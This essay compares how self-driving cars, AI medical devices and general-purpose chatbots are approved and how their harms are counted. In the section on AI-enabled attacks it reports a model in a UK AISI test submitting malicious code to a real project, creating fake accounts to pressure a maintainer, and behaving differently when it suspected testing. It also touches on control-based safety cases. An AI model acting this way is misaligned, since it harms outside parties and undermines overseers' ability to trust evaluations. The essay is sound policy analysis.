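OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026 to explain medical concepts and test results, help users prepare for appointments and suggest healthier habits, using records they upload. OpenAI wrote on the launch page that the product "is not intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Quincy Martin and Alex Peile note in the Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices*. In July, OpenAI launched Health in ChatGPT, a day after a lawsuit sought to block it, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI launches Health in ChatGPT a day after lawsuit seeks to block it* (2026).

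The patient in the example could upload the same three readings to a chatbot and ask whether to take more insulin. The language model itself would generate any dose in the reply, without a clinician's 40-unit limit. The dose might also vary with the wording of the question. OpenAI would need the FDA's permission to offer ChatGPT Health for this purpose. It might struggle to get that permission through a 510(k), because ChatGPT Health's technology is so different from d-Nav's.

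The narrower and more predictable product went through review, while the broader one did not. That is hard to justify by how dangerous each product is, but it makes more sense if review depends on what the maker claims. Patients rely on a maker's promise that a product treats their disease, and OpenAI made no such promise. The weakness of this rule is that bad advice can hurt people whether or not they have read the disclaimer.

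### How well chatbots judge urgency

Chatbots' mistakes matter most when someone is deciding whether to seek emergency care. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy and colleagues (2026) tested the chatbot soon after its launch. They ran 60 cases written by clinicians, covering 21 areas of medicine, in 16 variations each, which gave them 960 answers. In some variations, a friend or relative played down the symptoms.

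In the emergencies, ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough 52% of the time. It recognized classic emergencies such as strokes, but it advised some patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of too little insulin, to see a doctor within a day or two. In borderline cases, its advice also shifted when someone close to the patient played down the symptoms.

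The 52% figure is a poor estimate of how often the current product fails, because OpenAI has released much stronger models since then and a written case differs from a conversation with a worried patient. It is better evidence that a company could launch a health product with a serious weakness that a fairly simple test would have found.

A larger experiment suggests that testing the model alone isn't enough. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a comparison group used any source they liked.

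By themselves, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right kind of care in 56.3%. People using the same models identified a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and the right kind of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group. Some users left out important details, and some didn't use a correct suggestion.

All three models date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable. A better model might close some of the gap by asking better questions, but that needs testing with real users. UpDoc's maker had to run this kind of study before selling its app, but OpenAI did not have to.

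### Whether ChatGPT Health is already a device

Martin and Peile argued in May 2026 that ChatGPT Health is a medical device despite its disclaimer. OpenAI knows that people routinely ask ChatGPT about their health. It built a product that tailors answers to their medical records and, in Martin and Peile's view, did not include real safeguards against using it for diagnosis. Because the FDA can infer a product's intended use from its design and from how the company knows people use it, Martin and Peile think the agency could treat diagnosis as an intended use of ChatGPT Health. One function with a medical purpose would be enough to make the product a medical device, even if its other functions only supported a healthy lifestyle.

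The contrary reading is based more on the functions OpenAI actually offers. Under its existing software policy, the FDA does not treat general patient education as a device function, even when a program selects information for a particular patient. Explaining a test result before an appointment arguably fits that description. The FDA also chooses not to enforce its requirements for symptom checkers that use a checklist to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. A chatbot that did much the same might avoid review even if it were legally a device.

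A company's knowledge that people use its product for medical advice is also weak evidence, by itself, that the company intends that use. People diagnose themselves with search engines and medical textbooks, and the companies that make them know it, but hardly anyone thinks these products need clearance. Under the FDA's own regulation, merely knowing that doctors use an authorized device for an unapproved purpose isn't enough to show that the maker intends that use. This protection doesn't cover consumers using a product that the FDA has never reviewed, but a court might find the reasoning persuasive.

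Martin and Peile's argument about design seems stronger. ChatGPT Health can read someone's blood results and explain what they probably mean for that person, which a textbook can't do. If it routinely told users how to change their insulin, the FDA could reasonably conclude that OpenAI had designed it to do so.

Even then, the FDA could decide not to act. Martin and Peile think the agency should have to intervene, but the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), a case about the FDA, that courts generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. So far the FDA has mostly left general chatbots alone, and MedTech Dive describes them as currently outside the agency's purview.

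### The advisory meeting on therapy chatbots

Intended use is especially hard to define in mental health, because support for stress can gradually become treatment for depression. On 6 November 2025, the FDA consulted its Digital Health Advisory Committee about therapy chatbots. The chair began by excluding broadly available AI tools from the discussion, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). By then, the FDA had not authorized any mental health device that used generative AI.

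The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes the committee's discussion of a hypothetical prescription chatbot for an adult with major depression who had refused therapy from a person. The committee thought the chatbot could reach people earlier, especially in rural areas, but might invent information or miss cues that a human therapist would notice. It wanted a clinician to evaluate each patient before prescribing the chatbot, and wanted patients to have a plan in case their symptoms got worse. It also discussed a common scale for how independently such devices act, like the levels of autonomy for self-driving cars.

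The FDA then asked about versions with less and less human involvement. The maker might sell the chatbot without a prescription, let it diagnose depression by itself, or let it treat several conditions. The committee was more comfortable with these versions for mild symptoms than for moderate or severe depression. It wanted independent investigators to run long, high-quality trials, and thought these might need to show that an autonomous chatbot does as well as one with human involvement.

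Therapy chatbots can be tested in randomized trials. Nicholas Jacobson of Dartmouth described a trial of Therabot, a chatbot that his team trained on material written by experts, in which symptoms of depression, anxiety and eating disorders improved strongly. Examiners can measure whether a chatbot built to treat depression reduces its symptoms, but they lack such an outcome for a general-purpose model.

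Public speakers disagreed about products whose makers avoid medical claims. Thomas Hull spoke for Slingshot AI, which makes Ash, a chatbot for people with stress and relationship problems. He argued that wellness chatbots can remain low-risk under the FDA's existing rules. Diana Zuckerman, president of the health research group NCHR, replied that wellness and mental health overlap, and that a vulnerable user can quickly go from mild problems to a crisis. This is a serious problem for any rule based on intended use, because the maker's claim doesn't change when the user's condition does.

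Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that companies might use an FDA authorization to defend themselves when patients seek compensation. His concern is partly justified under American law, because the Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that premarket approval blocks many state-law claims that a device was unsafe. A 510(k) clearance usually doesn't block such claims. The strictest form of approval can therefore weaken liability, even though Shavell's theory suggests that using approval and liability together is generally best.

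### Ranking devices by independence and harm

On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In it, the agency considers ranking each device function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. The paper is not guidance, and the ranking has no legal force. The paper also does not address whether the FDA would need new legal powers.

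A function can give information, direct someone towards an action, act under a clinician's supervision, or act alone. Some of the FDA's examples appear below, as described in Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026).

| What the software does | Less serious if wrong | More serious if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Advises a person | Suggests hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Advises on chest pain or on changing an insulin dose |
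| Acts by itself | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke |

Advice about insulin ranks high in risk even though the software only produces words. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), the FDA suggests that adding "talk to your doctor" may not make such advice less directive. A conversation can also begin with general information and end with instructions, so the agency is considering how to judge whole conversations.

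On this ranking, a chatbot that suggested an insulin dose would be about as risky as UpDoc, and perhaps riskier because no clinician would have set its limits. But the ranking would apply only to functions that already count as medical devices. As Covington points out, the FDA did not settle which functions count, or how the ranking relates to its three existing classes of device. A company could still avoid the whole system if its disclaimer kept its product outside the definition of a medical device.

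For products it regulates, the FDA is considering an assessment modelled on how doctors qualify. The maker would first test the device's medical knowledge, safety behaviour and communication. It would then confirm the results under more realistic conditions, such as "shadow deployment", in which the device runs alongside real care without affecting it. Some devices would need a full clinical study, but others might not. The FDA would assess the finished device instead of the general-purpose model inside it.

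The tests would penalize both missed emergencies and needless trips to hospital. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 people who ask a chatbot for advice have an emergency. A chatbot that missed 52% of emergencies would fail to send 26 of those 50 people to hospital. One that sent everybody would miss none, but 950 people would go unnecessarily. Test results can't determine how many needless visits are worth accepting to catch one more emergency, so a regulator has to decide.

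Some lawyers question the FDA's authority over devices that could do a doctor's job (Law360, *FDA 'Competency' Take On AI Regs Sparks Legal Concerns*). States license doctors, and a July 2026 lawsuit accuses OpenAI of practising medicine without a licence (CBS News, *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims*, 2026). Self-driving software raised a similar problem because it is both equipment and driver, but states had already begun to issue permits for it.

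The FDA received more than 500 comments on its paper, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, supported the two scales in its *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), but only as a way to decide what evidence a device needs, not as a new classification system. It also worried that sharp boundaries would encourage makers to design around the categories instead of reducing risk, and asked the FDA not to presume that tools for patients are riskier.

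That last request is only partly convincing. The Chamber is right that information for a future appointment is less risky than an instruction to change a drug today. But the Cures Act excludes some advice software because professionals can check its advice, which most patients can't do.

Health care providers were more concerned about who would be responsible for mistakes. Vaidya (2026) reported in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for their devices' safety and performance, because those companies are best equipped to evaluate them.

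### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring after

The FDA also asked whether it should sometimes accept more uncertainty before sale in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerous advice in one conversation in 1,000. A test of 500 conversations before sale has a 61% chance of missing the problem. If patients have 100,000 conversations a day after release, about 100 a day will include dangerous advice. Clinicians who reviewed a random 1% of conversations would find about one a day, so they would notice the problem quickly, but only after patients had received the advice.

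A bigger test would be better in this example, because testing 3,000 conversations before sale would leave only a 5% chance of missing the problem. Monitoring is more useful for failures that nobody thought to test for, or that appear after an update. Updates are a particular concern when a device relies on another company's general-purpose model, because that company may change the model without involving the device maker. Such changes are hard to list in advance, so a change plan like UpDoc's would not easily cover them.

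Innolitics, which helps companies get their devices cleared, strongly supports the exchange. It argues that a study before sale covers only one version of a device and can bankrupt a small company before it earns anything. At the November meeting, Abrams said the FDA too often approves products first and evaluates problems later, and Zuckerman doubted that the understaffed agency could keep up with devices that change constantly. The FDA may also need new legal powers to require some of the monitoring, according to FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target*.

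An FDA pilot called TEMPO lets selected companies offer digital health devices and collect data from real patients without first getting the authorization they would normally need. The legal requirement remains, but the agency chooses not to enforce it against the participants, which is known as enforcement discretion. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent, according to MedTech Dive.

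The pilot could show whether monitoring products in use can replace evidence gathered before sale, but only if the FDA is prepared to stop a product that does badly. Under the pilot, an AI system can now provide therapy with the FDA's knowledge but without its prior approval. Less than a year earlier, the agency's advisers had asked for large, well-controlled trials before such systems treat children, and long, independent trials before the systems treat adults on their own.

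## How much harm each kind of product has done

The TEMPO pilot can work only if somebody counts the harm. Harm is counted far better for self-driving cars than for other AI products. American companies must report most collisions involving their self-driving cars, but nobody has to report most of the harm involving chatbots. Comparing totals would therefore make the cars look worse than they are, and might make chatbots look better than they are.

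### Crashes involving self-driving cars

The California Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts 218 injury crashes and two deaths reported to NHTSA since 2021. Of those crashes, 183 caused minor injuries and seven caused serious ones. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, cleaned the same federal data through August 2026 and found 241 crashes with at least a minor injury, so the Assembly's figure looks about right.

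These totals include crashes that the self-driving car did nothing to cause. In January 2025, for example, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and killed someone in another car. The totals leave out the pedestrian whom Uber's car killed in Tempe, because federal reporting began three years later.

The total number of crashes is less informative. Companies reported 927 in the year before June 2026, but many were trivial. In 41% of Waymo's reported collisions, neither vehicle's speed changed by as much as 1 mph. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal data can't show whether one company's vehicles crash more often than another's.

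### Waymo compared with human drivers

Waymo is the only company whose crash rate outsiders can calculate, because it voluntarily publishes its mileage. Its own researchers published the main peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), which covers 56.7 million miles. The largest reduction they found was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

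The independent study that found 68% fewer crashes, *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), came from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund. The researchers started with 977 incidents from 2021 to 2024 and removed about a quarter, such as those in car parks or with a person driving. They then read the company's description of each remaining crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They decided that only 22% would have been reported, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

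Waymo's cars had covered about 50 million driverless miles by then. Teoh and colleagues based their baseline on police-reported crashes over 222 billion miles of human driving in the same cities, excluding freeways. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All police-reportable crashes | 1.28 | 4.06 | 32% (25–40%) |
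| Crashes with injuries | 0.28 | 1.49 | 19% (11–32%) |
| Hitting another vehicle from behind | 0.04 | 0.43 | 9% (2–37%) |
| Being hit from behind | 0.26 | 0.43 | 60% (35–103%) |
| Crashes with cyclists | 0.06 | 0.05 | 119% (38–369%) |

Waymo's current figures, which run to June 2026 and cover 271 million miles, show 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers. Both rates are about two and a half times as high as those in the IIHS study, partly because Waymo counts any alleged injury and raises the human figure to allow for unreported crashes. But Waymo's rate is 18% of the human rate, almost the same as in the IIHS study. This is good evidence that the result doesn't depend on one way of counting, although both calculations rely on Waymo's own mileage figures.

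The evidence about deaths is much weaker. At the human rate in the IIHS data, cars covering 271 million miles would be involved in about six fatal crashes. If both deaths in the Assembly's count involved Waymo, its cars were in at most two fatal crashes, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time. Waymo's cars probably prevent deaths, but the evidence for that is mostly the injury figures.

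### Criticisms of the comparison

Many driverless cars are empty when they crash, so there are fewer people to hurt. Among the crashes Jang studied, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured someone, compared with 66% of those involving human drivers. The figure was 44% for driverless cars with passengers. Jang calculates that empty cars explain about 42% of the gap. This weakens the claim that Waymo's crashes are milder but has little effect on the finding that Waymo has fewer crashes.

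The companies also write the crash descriptions. Jang found 26 crashes in which the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car had hit the other vehicle. A language model that Jang used to analyze the descriptions relied on the companies' wording and identified the automated car as the striking vehicle in only seven of those crashes. The wording may mislead human readers too, though this matters more for deciding who hit whom than for counting crashes.

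Other drivers hit Waymo's cars from behind 40% less often than they hit each other, the IIHS estimates, so Waymo probably does not have a serious problem with cars braking so abruptly that other drivers run into them. Still, *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026), an analysis by NHTSA staff, found that the automated car was in front in 97% of rear-end crashes involving automated cars. NHTSA also investigated Cruise for hard braking, and the company changed its software.

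The choice of baseline is harder to settle, because the human average includes drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues accept that a car can beat this average without being "safe". Their results also varied by city. Waymo's cars had 76% fewer crashes than the human baseline in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had driven very little.

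Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) objects that the study counts only collisions, leaving out robotaxis that block ambulances or park in bicycle lanes and the traffic they add by driving around empty. The extra traffic alone is unlikely to cancel the safety benefit. Robotaxis have an injury crash rate 81% lower, so they would have to drive more than five times as many miles as the cars they replaced to be involved in as many injury crashes.

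Injury rates also leave out near misses, which is a more serious omission. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 because its cars had driven past stopped school buses. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA began checking whether the fix had worked, since most of the incidents reported to it happened after Waymo said the new software was in place (The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*). Waymo reported no collisions in its recall filing, and a fault like this doesn't affect the injury rate until someone is hurt.

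Driver-assistance systems need no permit because a person remains responsible for driving. When NHTSA closed an investigation of Tesla's Autopilot in 2024, it had found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a part. That is more deaths than federal records contain for self-driving cars, but these counts don't show which kind of system is more dangerous per mile, because people use driver assistance over far more miles and manufacturers often don't hear about crashes in cars they have sold.

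### Recalls of AI medical devices

The best available figures for medical devices are for recalls, not injuries. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked the FDA's recall database in November 2024 for 950 devices the agency had cleared. Companies had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. Wrong diagnoses or measurements caused 109 of the recalls, and another 44 involved devices that responded late or stopped working. Only 14 were for physical hazards.

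About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the 510(k) route. This suggests the FDA's review misses some faults that show up quickly in use.

Recall counts can overstate or understate harm. A company may recall a device before it hurts anyone, and some recalls need only a software update. But a patient whose scan was misread may never find out, and Lee and colleagues could not count software fixes that companies didn't label as recalls. They also had no figures for how many patients each device was used on, so 6.3% is the share of products with a known fault and is a poor measure of the risk to a patient.

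The study is more useful for judging what approval should require. The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported clinical testing (95% confidence interval 1.6–4.7). Ren, Fraser and Caiani (2026) studied 903 devices and also found more recalls where information about clinical studies was missing. Differences in testing may not fully explain the recalls, since publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices in Lee and colleagues' study but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suspect that investors push these companies to launch early, but their devices may also be more widely used, so someone is more likely to notice a fault.

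All 950 devices had been through the FDA, so the study can't show how much harm the FDA prevented by turning others away.

### Deaths linked to chatbots

Most public information about deaths linked to chatbots comes from lawsuits by the families. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, filed in October 2024, Megan Garcia blamed Character.AI for the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to one of its characters. A federal judge in Florida let most of the case proceed in May 2025. In January 2026, Character.AI and its co-defendant Google agreed to settle this case and several similar ones, so no jury decided whether the chatbot had caused the boy's death.

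The parents of Adam Raine, who died at 16, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court in August 2025. In *Raine v. OpenAI* they allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from confiding in his family. OpenAI denies that it caused his death and says ChatGPT urged him to seek help more than 100 times. By July 2026 a single proceeding in the same court covered a dozen cases about suicides and other mental health harms, according to the law firm Steptoe.

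In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs that they might be planning or intending suicide. With about 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. OpenAI produced the estimate with its own automated detection, and outsiders can't check it because they don't have access to the conversations.

This figure measures how many people in danger talk to ChatGPT, not how many it harms. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because they can use it at night without feeling judged. Crisis lines also get calls from many people who later die by suicide, but this doesn't mean that the lines are dangerous.

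The number of lawsuits is also weak evidence of harm, because a dozen lawsuits are compatible with ChatGPT either slightly raising or slightly lowering the risk of suicide. About 9 in every 100,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 800 million users were typical and the chatbot had no effect, about 72,000 of them would die this way each year. Raising or lowering the risk by 1% would mean about 720 more or fewer deaths a year.

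In an individual case, a transcript may still show that a chatbot discouraged someone from getting help, which would be a serious failure whatever the chatbot's average effect. But the transcript can't show what the person would have done without the chatbot, and courts will have to decide how much its replies contributed. Similarly, the tests in which chatbots underestimated medical emergencies show that bad advice is possible, but not how many patients followed it.

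### Attacks that used AI or came from it

Harm from cybercrime is easier to trace to an attack, though not always to the model. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used its Claude model to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort money from them. That November it reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 targets and broken into a few of them. In both cases people chose the victims and used Claude to carry out much of the attack.

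Some of the 2026 incidents were unintended, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without some safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and set up fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) found that no harm resulted.

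When the institute later replayed the scenario and told the model that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, the model attacked just as often. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Newer Claude models attacked less, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so it is unclear how much better they would behave in ordinary use.

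We can't calculate a rate from these incidents, because nobody publishes the number of tasks that agents carry out, and the public knows about most of the incidents because a developer or an institute chose to describe them. Anthropic appears often in this account partly because it publishes reports on misuse, so how often it appears isn't good evidence that criminals prefer its models.

### Harm that nobody has to report

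| Product | Best available count | Who supplies it | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-driving car | Crashes and injuries | Operators, under a federal order | Miles, published voluntarily by Waymo |
| AI medical device | Recalls | Manufacturers and the FDA, under federal law | None for patients treated |
| Chatbot | Lawsuits | Families and their lawyers | Weekly users, published by some companies |
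| Software agent | Individual incidents | Mostly developers, by choice | None |

Device makers must tell the FDA when they learn that a device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. American chatbot companies have no similar general duty. California's frontier AI law requires reports of critical safety incidents, but its definition mostly covers catastrophic risks and physical harm after a model escapes control or is stolen. One user's suicide and the extortion of 17 organizations would usually fall outside it. The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader and includes a death or serious harm to someone's health, but the reporting duty covers only the largest general-purpose models.

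Other sources fill a little of the gap. The Federal Trade Commission has ordered seven companies to provide information about companion chatbots, according to Steptoe. Volunteers also collect incidents from the news, but these are hard to match with a measure of use. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) calculated 1.67 driving incidents per million miles but warned against drawing strong conclusions from that rate, because the incidents came from several places while the mileage data covered only California.

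Companies' reporting on self-driving cars has gaps too, but California is closing some of them. Its motor vehicle department used to learn from news reports and social media that driverless cars had blocked a street. Since April 2026 it has required companies to report these stoppages, their crashes and their total mileage. Companies will have to keep reporting crashes to the state even if the federal government stops requiring crash reports.

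### Disasters that haven't happened

The figures so far concern fairly common kinds of harm. A fault shared by a whole fleet could make many cars crash at once, but each car can kill only a limited number of people. The worst disasters people fear from general-purpose models are much larger, such as a pandemic that a terrorist starts with a model's help. No such disaster has happened.

Four years of widely used chatbots without a catastrophe is weak evidence that the risk is small. Suppose the chance of a disaster that kills 100,000 people is 1% a year. The average would be 1,000 deaths a year, far more than anyone has traced to self-driving cars, yet the chance of four years without a disaster would be 96%. If the chance of a disaster were 0.01% a year, the average would be 10 deaths a year, and four years without one would be almost certain. The record so far barely helps distinguish these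 two cases. It is even less informative about future models, which will be able to do things that the models of 2023 could not.

Estimates of this risk have to come from tests of what models can do, and from near misses like the one in July.

### Whether the record supports stricter approval for machines

The record of average harm gives little reason to treat Waymo's cars more strictly than chatbots. The cars injure fewer people than the drivers they replace, and nobody knows whether chatbots do more good than harm to users in crisis. The case for driving permits is stronger for a company that has not yet driven much, because officials have to decide before the crash data exist. A reasonable system might require more of newcomers than of a fleet with a long public record.

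Permits could also be part of the reason for Waymo's good results, which would be an argument for keeping them. Comparing the cities doesn't settle this. Arizona relies mainly on companies' own certifications, and the IIHS found a larger reduction in crashes in Phoenix than in San Francisco, but Waymo's newer injury figures show the opposite. Waymo also uses much the same technology in both places, so whatever it did to satisfy California may have made its cars safer in Arizona too.

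The most useful missing data on self-driving cars would be every operator's mileage by month and place, including whether anyone was on board. IIHS researchers have asked for most of this, and supplying it would cost companies little because they already track their cars. Officials could then see whether cars from companies that passed a demanding review crash less often than cars from companies that didn't. For medical devices, the equivalent would be the number of patients treated and what happened to them.

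Measuring the harm done by chatbots requires a comparison group as well as a count. A company introducing a new safeguard could first give it to a randomly chosen half of its users. With 400 million people in each half and the suicide rate assumed above, a 2% difference in suicides over a year would be distinguishable from chance. The company would have to match accounts to death records, which would raise serious privacy problems. It could more easily measure how often users in each group contacted a crisis service, and let outside researchers check the results.

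## Whether a general-purpose model can be tested before release

A company can run a randomized experiment on its chatbot's users only after it has released the chatbot. An official deciding whether to approve the release must rely on tests. Tests work best when the examiner knows the conditions the product will face, has something to compare its performance with, and can tell when it has failed.

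A driverless taxi meets these requirements fairly well. Its operational design domain might be the streets of one city, below 45 mph and without snow, so the examiner knows where to test it. People already drive on the same streets, so their crash rate provides a baseline. Crashes are also easy to recognize and count.

A general-purpose model has no fixed domain of use. One user may ask it about a tax form while another asks about chest pain or the controls of a water plant. Some uses have a baseline for comparison, as in Bean and colleagues' experiment on medical advice, but no baseline covers everything a model does. Many failures are also hard to recognize because the harm often depends on something the examiner can't see, as with a phishing email.

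### What a test without failures can show

Even a perfect test record proves less than it seems to. If a system fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and each use is independent of the others, the chance of n uses without a failure is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, statisticians usually set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

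Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 uses without a failure, an examiner can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000, because a system that failed more often would usually have failed by then.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 paper by Kalra and Paddock, applied this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, and dividing three by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take about 12.5 years.

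One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 578 million. Kalra and Paddock estimate that measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars.

The distance also grows as human drivers get safer. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* reports a death rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives about 272 million miles. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* reports a rate of 1.02 for the first half of 2026, which gives about 294 million. The full-year figure is probably the fairer benchmark, because the first-half rate was also below the full-year rate in 2025.

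Waymo's driverless cars have now driven 271 million miles, almost the distance that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But Waymo accumulated those miles by running a commercial service for years, so no official could have had this evidence when deciding whether to allow the service.

### What 100,000 miles can show

California's minimum of 100,000 test miles is about 1/2,750 of the distance needed. The table shows how often a fleet would complete those miles without an incident, based on Kalra and Paddock's national rates for human drivers.

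| How dangerous the cars are | No deaths | No reported injuries | No reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As dangerous as human drivers | 99.9% | 93% | 83% |
| 10 times as dangerous | 99% | 46% | 15% |
| 100 times as dangerous | 90% | Under 0.1% | Almost never |

The minimum is therefore almost useless for detecting a high death rate. It works reasonably well for catching gross faults, because cars that crash ten times as often as human drivers would usually crash at least once. It works slightly less well than this suggests, because a safety driver sits in the car for half of the miles and can prevent some crashes.

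The mileage does give officials other information. Companies must report hard braking and any system failure that made a test driver take over, according to the California Assembly. These events are more common than crashes, so officials can learn more from them over a short distance.

California DMV's *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2025) explains that the department based its minimum of 50,000 miles with a safety driver on test data from companies it had already approved for driverless testing. The department did not derive the minimum from a level of risk, and the document says officials will not rely on the minimum alone.

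### How a safety case works

Officials need some other reason to trust the cars, and the company has to give one in its safety case. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Aerospace, car and healthcare companies now use them too.

A safety case starts with a claim about a system in particular conditions, for example that a taxi can drive around one city without a human driver at acceptable risk. The company lists the hazards that could make the claim false. It then breaks the claim into smaller claims about each hazard, until it can support each of them with evidence. It must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram, which makes a missing step easier to find.

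A self-driving taxi might encounter a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van about once every 100,000 miles. The company can stage or simulate this hazard 3,000 times. If the taxi never hits anyone, the rule of three puts the chance of a collision below 1 in 1,000 encounters. At one encounter per 100,000 miles, that is less than one such collision per 100 million miles. Showing the same thing by ordinary driving would take about 300 million miles.

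This shortcut works only if the simulated pedestrians move like real ones and the estimate of how often they step out is about right. The company must also have thought of the hazard. In 2023 a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped and then dragged her 20 feet. A list of hazards can easily leave out a sequence like that.

California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) says the safety case must cover part failures, situations the design can't handle even when every part works, AI-specific risks, cybersecurity and daily operations. Officials can ask outside experts to review it, but they don't automatically see all the evidence. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) says companies need only describe how their evidence supports the case, because the full evidence may be highly technical and very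 long. Companies must also explain which standards and methods they used.

Before allowing a commercial service, the department must be satisfied that the cars don't pose an "unreasonable risk". Covington points out that the rules don't define this phrase. California therefore also approves products under a broad principle, so cars and general-purpose models are less different than they seem. However, California's officials can later compare their judgement with the crash rate.

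### Safety cases for frontier models

A developer can run millions of test conversations with a chatbot without the risks of testing a car on the road. Under the rule of three, three million conversations without a failure would put the failure rate below one in a million, but only if the test conversations resembled real ones and the developer could reliably spot a failure.

But the rule describes average use, and people who want to misuse a model don't behave like average users. If one request in 10 million got past a model's safeguards, a random test of 3 million requests would miss the weakness about 74% of the time. A criminal who found a request that worked could use it repeatedly and share it.

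Researchers have tried to deal with such dangers through safety cases. The UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024, and Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to them in their safety policies. Some safety cases use an inability argument, which is that the model isn't capable enough to cause a particular kind of disaster. Others use a control argument, which is that monitoring and restrictions would stop the model even if it tried to cause harm.

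Feakins and colleagues, who study safety engineering and law at the University of York, think this work uses the name without enough of the method. One draft gives evidence for its claim that a model poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but no argument for why the evidence supports that claim. If a model fails 50 hacking exercises, someone still has to explain why it would also fail against real targets, because the exercises may have been harder than a real attack or the testers may have given the model poor tools.

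Their main criticism is that most of these safety cases consider only the finished model. An aircraft is safe to fly because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and test flights are only part of the evidence. A model's developer mostly argues that it tested the model and found nothing wrong. Feakins and colleagues want safety cases to cover earlier decisions too, such as changing the training to limit what a model can do with chemical or biological weapons. This would probably help, because a developer that kept such material out of the training data has a reason to expect the model to lack that knowledge, which makes a poor test score more convincing evidence that it does.

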